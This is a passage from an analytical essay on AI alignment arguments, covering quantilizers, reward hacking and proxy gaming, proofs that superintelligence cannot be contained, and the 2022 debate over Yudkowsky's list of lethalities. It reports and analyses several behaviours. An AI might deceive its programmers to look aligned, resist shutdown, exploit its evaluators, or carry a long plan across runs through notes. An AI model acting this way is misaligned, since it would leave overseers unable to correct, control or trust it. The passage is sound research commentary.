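Wentworth's answer is to look for "true names", definitions precise enough to hold up under any amount of optimization. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. Making the signal uncorrelated with the secrets isn't enough, because an adversary may still recover them from subtler statistics. But if the signal has zero mutual information with the secrets, the adversary cannot learn anything about them from it. One reader objected that nobody could confirm that a real device leaks exactly nothing, though a tiny leak may do little harm. The larger difficulty is that nobody has true names for the concepts alignment needs. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) is still looking for robust definitions of "manipulation" and "respect for preferences".

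A *quantilizer* limits how hard an AI optimizes a proxy, on the assumption that the proxy will break if pushed too far. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one base action in a million is catastrophic, the risk is therefore at most one in ten thousand, even if the proxy ranks every catastrophe at the top. (Best-of-100 sampling gives the same bound, because an answer cannot win more often than it appears among the candidates.) Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, prefers this approach to a search for true names, because it defines "too much optimization" and then avoids it.

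The guarantee depends on a safe base distribution and on developers having modest goals. If every decision carried the maximum risk the guarantee allows, a quantilizer making 10,000 independent decisions would have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. If developers want an action that a person would choose only once in a billion tries, they need q to be about a billionth, which raises the bound above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Yudkowsky would add that somebody else will build the stronger system anyway.

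Christiano is most optimistic about a reward function that gets smarter alongside the AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something like this can work in their model. If the proxy always counts the attributes where extra resources would do the most good, and the AI wastes nothing, then small enough steps always increase true value. In the table above, counting revenue and engagement is right until all four attributes reach 5, at which point the designers should stop. They can do so only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for them to react and does not interfere when they change its goal.

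Experience with retraining is less encouraging. Gao and colleagues estimate that the benefit of splitting training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, grows as log k, so going from 10 rounds to 100 helps only as much as going from 1 to 10. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing returns and warns that evaluators that reason better are not necessarily harder to exploit. Christiano's proposal requires the evaluator to become harder to exploit at least as fast as the AI gets better at exploiting it.

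Alex Turner argued in 2022 that alignment doesn't require a robust grader, because an AI need not optimise a grader at all. Someone who cares about a friend's health looks for ways to help the friend, not for ways to fool themselves about how the friend is doing, such as taking a drug that would convince them all was well. Their judgement has plenty of flaws, but they aren't searching for them. On this view, reward shapes what an AI comes to want, but the AI need not want reward itself. Christiano agrees that training on a reward does not generally produce an AI that is motivated to maximise it.

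A commenter on Demski's post makes a similar case with diamonds. Suppose developers reward an AI only for approaching diamonds. If the first few updates attach to its concept of a diamond rather than a concept of the training process, it may go on wanting diamonds and never develop an interest in the reward. Demski argues that rewards alone cannot rule out an AI that wants reward, since it would behave the same way in training. Both claims can be true, and researchers have begun to measure how often training produces each kind of AI.

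Turner's approach offers no guarantee that a well-designed reward will produce a good goal. Developers would have to find out which concept the AI had learned to value from the reward, perhaps by inspecting its internals. According to item 27, they should not train against whatever tool they use for this. The concept might itself be a rough proxy. An AI rewarded for approaching diamonds could have learned to want anything that sparkles, in which case cut glass would satisfy it.

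## Mathematical proofs that alignment is impossible

Several papers argue that no program can read an AI's code and work out whether the AI could ever do harm, and some conclude that alignment is impossible. Most of these papers build on a proof that Alan Turing published in 1936.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts down from ten to zero eventually stops, but one that counts up from ten until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Running the program is not a reliable way to find out, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

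Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program, Halts, could do this. We could then write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code and runs Halts to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own code. Contrary then runs for ever if Halts outputs "stops", and stops if Halts outputs "runs for ever". When Contrary is given its own code, Halts's output about it is therefore wrong, so a program that is always right cannot exist. A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no program can answer every case correctly.

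In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. He proved that a property is undecidable if some programs have it, others lack it, and it depends on what the program computes rather than on how its code is written. "Sorts every list correctly" and "never gives a harmful answer" are both such properties.

### From halting to harm

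Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They treat a superintelligence as a program, R, that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world. It is *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that always determines correctly whether running R on D will harm people. Their proof that there is no such function goes like this:

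1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something that harms people.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T never stops, HaltHarm never gets there. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

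Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence. The proof is sound, but to apply it to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program, that the world can supply any input, and that at least one harmful action is available.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while developers care about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

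That is true, but HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and no procedure can predict what it will do on every input. I think the weaker point is the assumption that an AI able to run any program must resemble HaltHarm. A web browser runs almost any program a web page sends it, but inside a barrier meant to stop the program from deleting the user's files. Such barriers sometimes have bugs, but Turing's proof doesn't imply that they must. HaltHarm is unpredictable because its author attached a harmful action to the end of an arbitrary computation. CSER similarly points out that engineers could design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

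A controller also doesn't have to predict everything in advance. It could let HaltHarm run T for as long as it likes and block the step that comes next. Or it could block whatever it cannot show to be harmless. The second strategy does not count as containment under the definition above, because it would also block some harmless actions, but it would keep people safe. (Recognising a harmful step is harder when nobody has labelled it, which is the problem overseers have had throughout.)

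Alfonseca and colleagues concede much of this. The abstract of the 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* called "such containment" impossible, and the 2021 version changed this to "total containment". They add that approximate methods might get the error rate arbitrarily low, though never to zero, and that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety. They doubt we can be as relaxed about a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory does not settle the matter.

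### Software that comes with a proof

One way to test a proof that alignment is impossible is to check whether the same reasoning would rule out sorting programs. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. Correct sorting is also extremely rare. Five different numbers can come in 120 orders, so there are 120^120, or about 3 × 10^249, ways of assigning an output order to each input order, and exactly one of them always sorts. Yet programmers routinely write sorting programs and can prove that they work.

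They can do the same for much larger programs. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and it comes with a computer-checked proof that its translations preserve what the code does. When researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with random programs, they reported more than 325 bugs but found no mistranslations in the parts of CompCert that the proof covered. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The core has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took around 200,000 lines and 20 person-years of work.

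This is consistent with Rice's proof that no checker can handle every program, always give an answer and never be wrong. Proof checkers don't have to decide whether every program is safe, because they accept only programs that come with a proof. They reject many safe programs, but engineers can accept this because they choose which programs to write. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is about this kind of limitation. A rulebook that misses some safe programs is still useful if it certifies one that does what the engineers need.

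Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate undecidability with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many marks as possible before stopping. No procedure can identify them all, and the 2021 paper mentions about 40 machines with five states whose behaviour nobody had worked out. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, settled the behaviour of every five-state machine and checked the proof by computer.

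Undecidability rules out a universal safety checker, but developers don't need one if they can build an AI together with a proof that it is safe. The comparison with verified software doesn't show that they can. Sorting can be specified in a sentence, but nobody has a formula for "does not harm people", and observing behaviour will not supply one without further assumptions. The seL4 team also wrote their code with the proof in mind, whereas nobody chooses the billions of numbers that training produces.

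Real computers have limited memory, so every question about them is decidable in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* points out that checking the safety of a fixed finite system is still PSPACE-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast for every system. It concludes that no universal procedure can certify a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. Like the undecidability results, this doesn't rule out verified software, because the engineers who verified it did not need a universal procedure.

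### *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims to give five separate proofs that alignment is impossible. It defines an AI's policy as perfectly safe if no input leads to a harmful output, and its alignment error, ε, as the share of inputs that lead to one. It argues that safe policies take up no volume in the space of possible networks, that checking safety is intractable, that disasters are too rare to learn from, that the rules of safety are too long for any network to store, and that training for capability works against safety.

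The proof about checking is the best of the five. Given a logical formula with m true-or-false variables, one can build a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so a method that did it quickly in every case would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems that have no known fast solution. Chip designers face the same problem when they check that two circuits always give the same output, and they routinely solve it for the circuits they design.

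Yao argues that the difficulty also applies to imperfect safety, including a standard of one failure in a billion. But the proof covers only error rates below 1/2^m. One in a billion is below that threshold only when m is 29 or less, and then the policy has at most 537 million inputs, which a computer can try one by one. For larger systems, the proof does not apply to that standard, and random testing can help. Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Yao replies that a capable AI may seek out the rare inputs on which it fails. That is a good reason to distrust random tests, but it is a worry about the AI's motives and does not follow from the theorem.

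The proof that robustly safe networks take up no volume in parameter space fails. In the proof, each network has a safety margin that changes continuously with its parameters, and a network counts as robustly safe if its margin is at least some fixed amount. But then any network that exceeds the required margin is surrounded by other safe networks, so the safe ones do take up volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%, when a set with no volume should have produced none.

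Another theorem of Yao's is meant to extend such results from perfect safety to any error tolerance. Its proof assumes that every policy with an error of at most ε also has an error of at most some smaller number, but only the converse is true.

The remaining claims do badly on parity tests:

- **Storage.** Yao supposes that only one function is safe out of all those a system could compute, which makes safety a one-in-10^308 accident for inputs of ten bits. The same is true of testing whether a number is even, which beginners manage in one line. Yao also says that laws and taboos contain more information than a network can hold, but gives no figure for either. No lawyer has memorised the statute book.
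- **Rare disasters.** Seeing a one-in-a-million disaster takes about a million real examples. Aircraft engineers do not wait for them. They fire dead birds into running engines, and pilots practise engine failures in simulators.
- **Training.** Capability is supposed to need broad patterns and safety sharp exceptions, so that improving one erodes the other. But English is full of sharp exceptions, such as "went" for the past tense of "go", and language models learn them as they become more capable.

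All five rest on what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. We use machine learning because we cannot list all the rules for a task, but teaching a network to be safe would require examples covering every rule, and choosing those examples would require the list. By this reasoning no network could learn to recognise cats, yet networks do, with occasional mistakes. At most, the paradox shows that a system that learns from examples will make some mistakes.

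Yao also claims that one policy can defeat every alignment technique on any list, which would be a universal objection of the strongest kind. A simple counterexample is to replace the policy with one that always gives a safe default answer. This technique is useless, but the theorem does not require techniques to be useful, and its own proof assumes that such a replacement policy exists.

One of Yao's theorems does hold up. For any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but fails on another input. The same is true of sorting programs, and in both cases it is a good reason not to treat test results as proof.

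### Networks that can approximate anything

A second paper by Yao (2025), *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, goes further. Universal approximators are models, such as neural networks, that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if they are large enough. Yao calls a point "catastrophic" if a small change in the input there causes a large change in the output, whether or not the result is harmful.

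Yao argues that nearly all functions are full of such points, that useful tasks involve them, and that a model able to approximate any function must be able to reproduce them. Yao concludes that every useful universal approximator fails catastrophically. Yao also infers that anything able to detect these failures, verify or interpret a network, or solve alignment would have to be a universal approximator, and would therefore be unsafe too. Yao uses this to dismiss debate, constitutional AI (training on written principles), interpretability and AI-assisted alignment research in a few lines.

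The proof wrongly assumes that every model of a given kind does what models of that kind can do. Polynomials are universal approximators over any limited range, but the polynomial y = x/2 simply halves every change in its input. Mathematical software safely uses polynomials to calculate sines. All the corollaries depend on the same assumption, so they fail too. Yao's premise about typical functions is also doubtful. Yao cites Hassler Whitney, who proved that a typical smooth map of the plane is well behaved except along certain curves, which have zero area.

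For real networks, Yao counts inputs as unstable if they are near a "fold", where a network built from straight pieces switches from one piece to the next. By this measure, a network with 100 neurons is unstable over 43% of its inputs. But only the slope changes abruptly at a fold, not the output. The function that returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise has a fold at 0, yet changing its input by 0.01 never changes its output by more than 0.01. In one example, Yao calculates that the largest safe network would have a size of about 0.00003, but the smallest possible network has a size of 1. Even a single neuron fails this standard, so it is little help in identifying which AIs are dangerous.

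Yao is right that researchers can often make a network misclassify a picture by altering it imperceptibly. That is evidence about the networks people have trained so far, and a good reason not to rely on them where someone might tamper with the input.

### Filters that leave some harm behind

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, make a narrower claim. They define safety as a probability of exactly zero that a language model gives a harmful answer, and argue that support-preserving alignment training and a bounded filter cannot together achieve it. Training is *support-preserving* if every answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. A filter is *bounded* if it can query the model only a limited number of times for each prompt. They say they are not arguing that alignment is impossible.

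The part about training is close to a restatement of the definition. It also applies to arithmetic, because a language model typically gives every text some probability, including "5" as the answer to 2 + 2. The size of the probability matters. If each answer had a 10^−15 chance of being harmful, the chance of getting any harmful answer in a trillion would be about one in a thousand. The theorem doesn't distinguish a 10^−15 chance per answer from a chance of one in ten.

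The argument about filters has more substance. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, someone could construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter could distinguish from its harmless ones. Email scanners have the same problem with encrypted attachments, which some mail systems simply refuse. A filter could also refuse everything, and if it always returned "I can't help with that", it would let no harm through. The paper's general proposition therefore holds only if the filter has to choose one of the model's own answers.

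The experiments had this restriction. With the largest model, the best filter reduced the share of harmful answers from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. With the smallest, the figures were 42%, 28% and 26%. Dutt and colleagues call this levelling off a "harm floor". But the filters and the scoring both relied heavily on keywords, so the floor may be due more to these particular filters than to a limit of filters in general. The result still shows that this kind of training plus a filter does not guarantee that the model will never produce a harmful answer.

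### What "not solvable" means

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) defines a system as aligned if it meets a specified target. Großmann doubts that human values provide such a target, but argues that even with one, nobody can reliably build or certify a complex AI that meets it under open-ended conditions. The evidence includes that even simple properties of networks are hard to verify, that monitoring has limits, and that training tends to optimise proxies.

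Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable and that worst-case results do not make every system hard to verify, so "not solvable" means that no general guarantee is available. Bridge-building is not solvable in that sense either, because no engineer can guarantee that a bridge will survive every load and earthquake. Großmann also cites Alfonseca and colleagues for the claim that a monitor cannot decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. But their proof is about predicting what a program will do before it runs, and a monitor could block HaltHarm's last step without solving the halting problem.

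The better argument is about scale. If an AI fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails a thousand times a day. Großmann adds that failures can spread if AIs copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that behave worse. Whether so many failures are tolerable depends on how bad a single one can be. They plainly are tolerable if a chatbot is giving wrong dates, but not if one failure could kill everyone. This argument, however, doesn't depend on any proof about verification.

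Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, draw the stronger conclusion from Turing and Gödel that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. They argue that such systems will behave in undecidable ways, so no outside system can fully control them. But undecidable behaviour can be harmless. For example, a program could run any program it receives and display "finished" if that program stops. The message is harmless, but no procedure can always predict whether it will appear.

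### Building systems that are guaranteed to halt

If developers can't check arbitrary programs for alignment, they can restrict what they build. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI from operations with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. They assume a judge function, J(i, o), which returns "true" if o is an acceptable output for input i. They count an AI as aligned if J returns "true" for its output on every input.

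An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always stops. Melo and colleagues suggest passing its output to the judge and replacing any output the judge rejects with a default it accepts. The combined system is then aligned by construction. This guarantee can fail when developers run the network in a loop, as they do with agents that plan, act and plan again, because a system that never stops may never give the judge an output to check. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

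Halting alone does not make alignment decidable, despite the paper's title. For example, a program could receive a number n, run some other program T for n steps, and give a harmful output if T has stopped by then, or print "hello" if it has not. This program always stops, but it is harmless on every input only if T never stops, so deciding whether it is harmless would require solving the halting problem. Limiting the length of the inputs, as Melo and colleagues do for their networks, makes the question decidable, but there are still 2^L possible inputs of L bits to check. They acknowledge that a decidable question may be intractable. The filter avoids both problems because it has to check only the output the system is about to release.

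Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that halting does not guarantee alignment. A program can do a lot of damage in one second and then stop. They also suggest a reward that shrinks over time until the penalty for continuing outweighs the value of any result. This would work only on an AI that already wanted the reward its designers had specified. A fixed limit on steps does not depend on what the AI wants, though an agent that leaves notes for its next run could carry out a long plan across many short runs.

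### The consensus theorem

Computer scientists have faced a valid proof that something they badly needed could not be guaranteed. Computers that hold copies of a bank's records have to agree on each transaction, even if one of them crashes. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in this situation if messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive.

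A computer cannot tell whether another computer has crashed or is just slow. If it waits, it may wait forever, and if it goes ahead, the slow computer may have decided something else. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that there is always a starting position from which either decision is possible. From any position where both decisions are possible, an unlucky sequence of delays can lead to another such position, so the computers may never decide.

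They wrote in the same paper that the problem might still be solvable in practice under more realistic assumptions about timing or less strict requirements. Michael Ben-Or relaxed the requirements by letting the computers toss coins, so that they eventually agree with probability 1. Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer changed the timing assumptions, so that delays eventually stay within some limit. Widely used protocols such as Paxos never allow two computers to reach different decisions, and they reach a decision if the network behaves well for long enough.

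Database engineers gave up the guarantee of a decision because a delay does a bank much less harm than contradictory records, which can ruin it. The halting results leave AI developers a similar choice. They could accept a controller that blocks some harmless actions as long as it never allows a harmful one. But the database engineers could write down exactly what it meant for computers to agree, and nobody can yet write down what counts as harm. A stalled transaction could also usually wait, whereas owners will have a reason to switch off a controller that blocks too much useful work.

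## The 2022 debate over Yudkowsky's list of lethalities

In June 2022 Yudkowsky collected many of these objections in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The list has 43 numbered items in three sections. In Section A, Yudkowsky argues that somebody has to solve alignment soon and at full difficulty. Section B, by far the longest, gives technical arguments that the solutions people hope for won't work. Section C is about alignment researchers. He thinks most of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed.

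Some items, such as item 35 on having AIs check one another, apply to only one kind of plan. Others, such as those on persuasion and proxies, apply to almost anything developers might build. Together they look like a universal objection, with a separate reason why each approach would fail.

Item 3 introduces the *first critical try*, Yudkowsky's name for the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everyone if misaligned. Developers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems, but a mistake on this try would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having no second try. If, after every catastrophe, people could go back four years and start again, he would expect them to find out within a century which ideas work. Developers also have a deadline, because other groups will soon be able to build the same kind of AI (item 4). Yudkowsky thinks either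 restriction alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards.

### A low standard and a missing textbook

In the preamble, Yudkowsky says he would accept a method that let developers get a powerful AI to carry out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He says he isn't asking for a proof of safety or for an AI with perfect values. This makes the miscalibration reading hard to apply to the list as a whole, since a critic can hardly say that he asks for too much, though they can still say that he is wrong about the odds.

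He also denies that anything on the list is impossible in principle, or even beyond human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. People lack what he calls the textbook from the future, which would contain the simple methods that work. He illustrates this with an example from neural network design. Each unit in a network passes its input through a simple function, and most researchers once used sigmoids, S-shaped curves whose slope is never more than ¼. Training sends corrections backwards through the network and multiplies them by the slope at each layer. Ignoring the effect of the network's weights, ten layers therefore shrink a correction by a factor of at least a million. The ReLU function, max(x, 0), has a slope of 1 wherever x is positive, so it doesn't shrink the correction there. It is simpler than a sigmoid and works much better, but researchers took decades to adopt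 it. Yudkowsky expects researchers to still be using the equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try.

The preamble and the rest of the list make claims about two different sets of schemes. Let E be all the schemes that could exist, and N the ones that people could find and get working in time:

∃s ∈ E: s works (the preamble)

∀s ∈ N: s fails (the rest of the list)

Both can be true, because N may be a tiny part of E. So even if every item on the list is sound, the impossibility reading does not follow, though the redirection reading might.

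The textbook also gives a parity test for individual items. Yudkowsky thinks that people who had it would probably succeed, so any item that implies they must fail proves too much by his own standards. Item 3 passes because they would also get only one critical try but could get it right. The items about unpredictable plans (28 to 30) pass too. The textbook's readers could not foresee everything their AI would do, but they would not need to if its design were good enough.

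### Whether item 24 contradicts the preamble

Item 24 is harder to reconcile with the preamble. Yudkowsky distinguishes two approaches to alignment and calls both "unsolvable". One is a *sovereign*, an AI that wants exactly what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, so that they could safely let it run without being able to stop it. The other is a *corrigible* AI, which doesn't share all our values but lets people correct it and switch it off. Yudkowsky warns that anyone who blurs the two can always escape an objection to one by switching to the other. For example, someone who is told that human values are too complicated to teach can reply that the AI need only defer to us. If then told that deference is unnatural for a capable agent, they can reply that an AI with our values would have no reason to resist.

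If these are the only two approaches and neither can work, the textbook would have no method to describe. But Yudkowsky's objection to the sovereign is that our values are too complicated to teach "on-the-first-try", which doesn't rule out teaching them eventually.

His objection to corrigibility has no such time limit. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, he argues, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He compares making it accept shutdown to training a system to understand arithmetic and then getting it to believe, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. Taken literally, this comparison fails the textbook test, since no textbook could make that sum consistent with the rest of arithmetic. But Yudkowsky himself says only that corrigibility "looks unworkable", though less so than a sovereign.

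"Unsolvable" in item 24 can be read charitably as short for "unsolvable in time, on the first critical try", as the preamble tells readers to expect. This reading makes the list consistent, but it turns item 24 into a forecast of how long a solution will take to find, and the comparison with arithmetic doesn't help estimate that time. The most direct evidence is in item 23, where Yudkowsky reports that MIRI looked without success for a formula describing an agent that accepts being switched off but does not seek it.

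### Christiano's reply

Christiano posted *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* later the same month. He agrees that AI could deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision. He also points out that researchers in other fields usually pick problems that are just within reach, whereas nobody has checked that alignment is solvable. His main complaint is that Yudkowsky's conclusions are much stronger than his arguments support.

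According to Christiano, Yudkowsky often equivocates between two claims: that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, and that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, had to unfold correctly on the first try because nobody could repair it about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, but engineers could still learn from tests on the ground. In 2018, one test shook screws and washers loose from the covers of its sunshield. Engineers fixed the fault, and the telescope later unfolded properly in space.

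Yudkowsky acknowledges in item 3 that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but in items 10 to 15 he gives his reasons for doubting that it will be enough. He argues that developers have to train an AI where mistakes are survivable, and that what it learns must still hold up when a mistake would be fatal. Greater intelligence also gives the AI new options and new ways of thinking, so a problem that developers have patched may come back. Christiano replies that nobody plans to make one big leap from safe training to dangerous use, since developers can keep training as the system gradually improves. That makes each step smaller, but at some step the AI still becomes able to overpower people.

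Christiano also accuses Yudkowsky of moving from the fact that a technique does not immediately solve a problem to the conclusion that research on it won't help. A research programme leaves later researchers free to choose the details. Let i stand for one way of carrying out a technique, and W(i) for "i works". Someone who finds a flaw in today's version, i₀, has shown

¬W(i₀)

but to show that the research is hopeless they need

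∀i ¬W(i)

for every version that future researchers could reach. Yudkowsky's item 27, for instance, is about training an AI against a detector of hostile thoughts. Researchers might instead keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to stop. Christiano thinks a critic should at least address the strongest existing version of a proposal, and then ask whether the objection is the kind that people will find hard to overcome as they learn more. He adds that Yudkowsky readily assumes that future AIs will find some way to cause trouble, but does not give future humans the same credit for finding ways to prevent it.

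This is a good reply to an objection that applies to only one version of a technique, but not to one that applies to every version. If an AI could persuade any judge of anything, no version of a scheme that relies on a judge would work. So a proposer who relies on the quantifier still has to check which versions each objection covers.

### Which of these replies say that the list proves too much

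Most of Christiano's reply does not accuse Yudkowsky of proving too much. When Christiano says that having one critical try is compatible with learning beforehand, or that a critic has ignored later versions of a technique, he is pointing to a gap between a premise and a conclusion, which he can do without showing that the same reasoning leads to something false elsewhere.

The step from "this does not solve it at once" to "research on it will not help" does fail a parity test, though, and the test case is Yudkowsky's own. In 1990 a critic could have correctly observed that networks of sigmoids train badly once they have many layers, and still have been badly wrong to conclude that research on neural networks was a waste of time.

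Christiano comes closest to making the charge himself when he discusses corrigibility. He argues that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. If MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility showed that it was unworkable, those problems would seem to be unworkable too, and they plainly aren't. This is a complete "proves too much" argument, but it shows only that MIRI's failure isn't strong evidence. It doesn't address Yudkowsky's other argument, that accepting shutdown conflicts with almost any goal.

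### The problems that appear late

In item 13, Yudkowsky argues that many problems of superintelligence will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. His example is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned and deceive its programmers. He suggests that, if we know nothing else, we should guess that around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after this one.

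This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single problem. If deception is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, there is a 50% chance that either less than a quarter or more than three quarters of the problems come after it. The estimate also doesn't show when the AI becomes dangerous. If deception appears in fairly weak systems, many of the later problems could also appear in systems whose failures people would survive.

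Yudkowsky considers whether researchers could deliberately produce late problems early. For that to be enough, he says, they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions in the laboratory that still work on the real thing. An AI that really can defeat its creators and knows it, the problem described in item 14, may be especially hard to reproduce. Researchers can set up an imitation, but he expects training against the resulting behaviour to produce only local patches, which would break in a superintelligence.

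Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He concedes that if they fail to solve deception, they will miss other problems too, but says this hardly changes the overall chance of success, because failing to solve deception would be fatal anyway and solving it would let them study whatever problems come next. The claim that they could study later problems assumes that those problems will also appear while mistakes are still survivable. Yudkowsky denies this in item 14, and solving deception would not by itself show he is wrong.

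### Eight researchers at DeepMind

In August 2022 eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published their personal opinions on the list's items in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They broadly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that some problems first appear in dangerous settings, and that human weaknesses make it hard to contain an AI. They disagreed most with items 6, 24, 39 and 42. In item 6 Yudkowsky says that an AI must perform some decisive act to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and in item 42 he complains that the world has no plan.

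Two respondents mostly agreed with the item on the first critical try but called it misleading and pointed to Christiano's distinction. Another said it would be a truism if "dangerous" just meant that failure leads to extinction. The team was divided on item 13. One respondent expected many problems to appear early and many others late, and another mostly disagreed with the item because researchers would be able to demonstrate the problems beforehand. Even those who agreed with item 14 thought researchers could study similar problems in safe settings.

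The team largely accepted the premise of the universal objection about corrigibility, stated in item 23, that an agent that plans everything around outcomes does not naturally accept correction. But they rejected the conclusion in item 24 that this makes corrigible AI unworkable, because they thought developers might be able to avoid building agents that plan so purely around outcomes. The respondents noticed that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk, and they wished they had scored the two separately.

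### One objection to many plans

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published in July 2022, Soares raised the same difficulty against one research plan after another. He calls it the *sharp left turn*, the point at which an AI's abilities begin to apply far beyond its training while the properties that kept it aligned do not. His analogy is human evolution, the example Yudkowsky used in item 21. Once people could build up knowledge in culture instead of genes, their abilities grew rapidly and they invented birth control.

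Most of the exchanges in the essay are imaginary dialogues, and Soares warns that they may misrepresent the people named. In one, a researcher hopes to train AIs to be truthful, and Soares asks what would keep them truthful after the sharp left turn. Another plan uses a second system to report what the first one knows, so that training can remove bad intentions early. Soares answers that some of the new abilities may not come from training, so training may not be able to correct them. He adds that the first system may soon think in concepts the second cannot read. If the second system keeps up, it will have gone through its own sharp left turn, and something will have to keep it honest too. Soares also expects that dividing the work among many narrow AIs would fail, because either they will be too weak to matter or one of them will contain a general intelligence, which would still have to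 be aligned.

This comes close to a universal objection, but Soares makes exceptions. John Wentworth's research on whether different minds converge on the same concepts would address a large part of the difficulty if it succeeded, as would very ambitious work on reading AIs' internals. Soares doubts that either will succeed, but considers the problem "normally hard" and neglected rather than extraordinarily hard. He therefore recommends shifting effort within alignment research towards the central difficulty.

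Soares and Christiano agree more than the tone of the debate suggests about how separate hopes for alignment add up. Christiano says these hopes, like worries about alignment, can be disjunctive, meaning only one has to come true. Soares would start to think the odds favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent approaches, each of which would solve the problem if it worked. If the approaches were fully independent and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If all hundred depended on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as low as 1%. Soares thinks most current plans share such an assumption, which is that no sharp left turn will happen.

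That makes it important to find out whether the turn is coming, but Soares offers little help. Some people said they would change their minds if language models were strangely bad at ethical questions. Soares replied that the theory does not predict this, and that it predicts little other advance evidence. The theory could be true and still give nobody a reason to believe it beforehand, like the claim that emeralds are grue, which agrees with every observation made before 2100. Its support has to come from the comparison with human evolution. Christiano considers that comparison weak, partly because developers can deliberately shape an AI's training.

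### Corporations, soldiers and governments

Katja Grace made the most explicit "proves too much" charge of 2022 in an essay for AI Impacts at the end of August, which addressed the general case for catastrophe rather than Yudkowsky's list. That case has three steps: advanced AIs will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and AIs with such goals will probably take control of the future. Grace substituted corporations for AIs at every step and reached a conclusion that almost nobody believes. Grace suggests that if the argument about corporations is flawed, the future with AI might look rather like the present, in which powerful organisations with imperfect goals cause problems that other organisations mostly keep in check.

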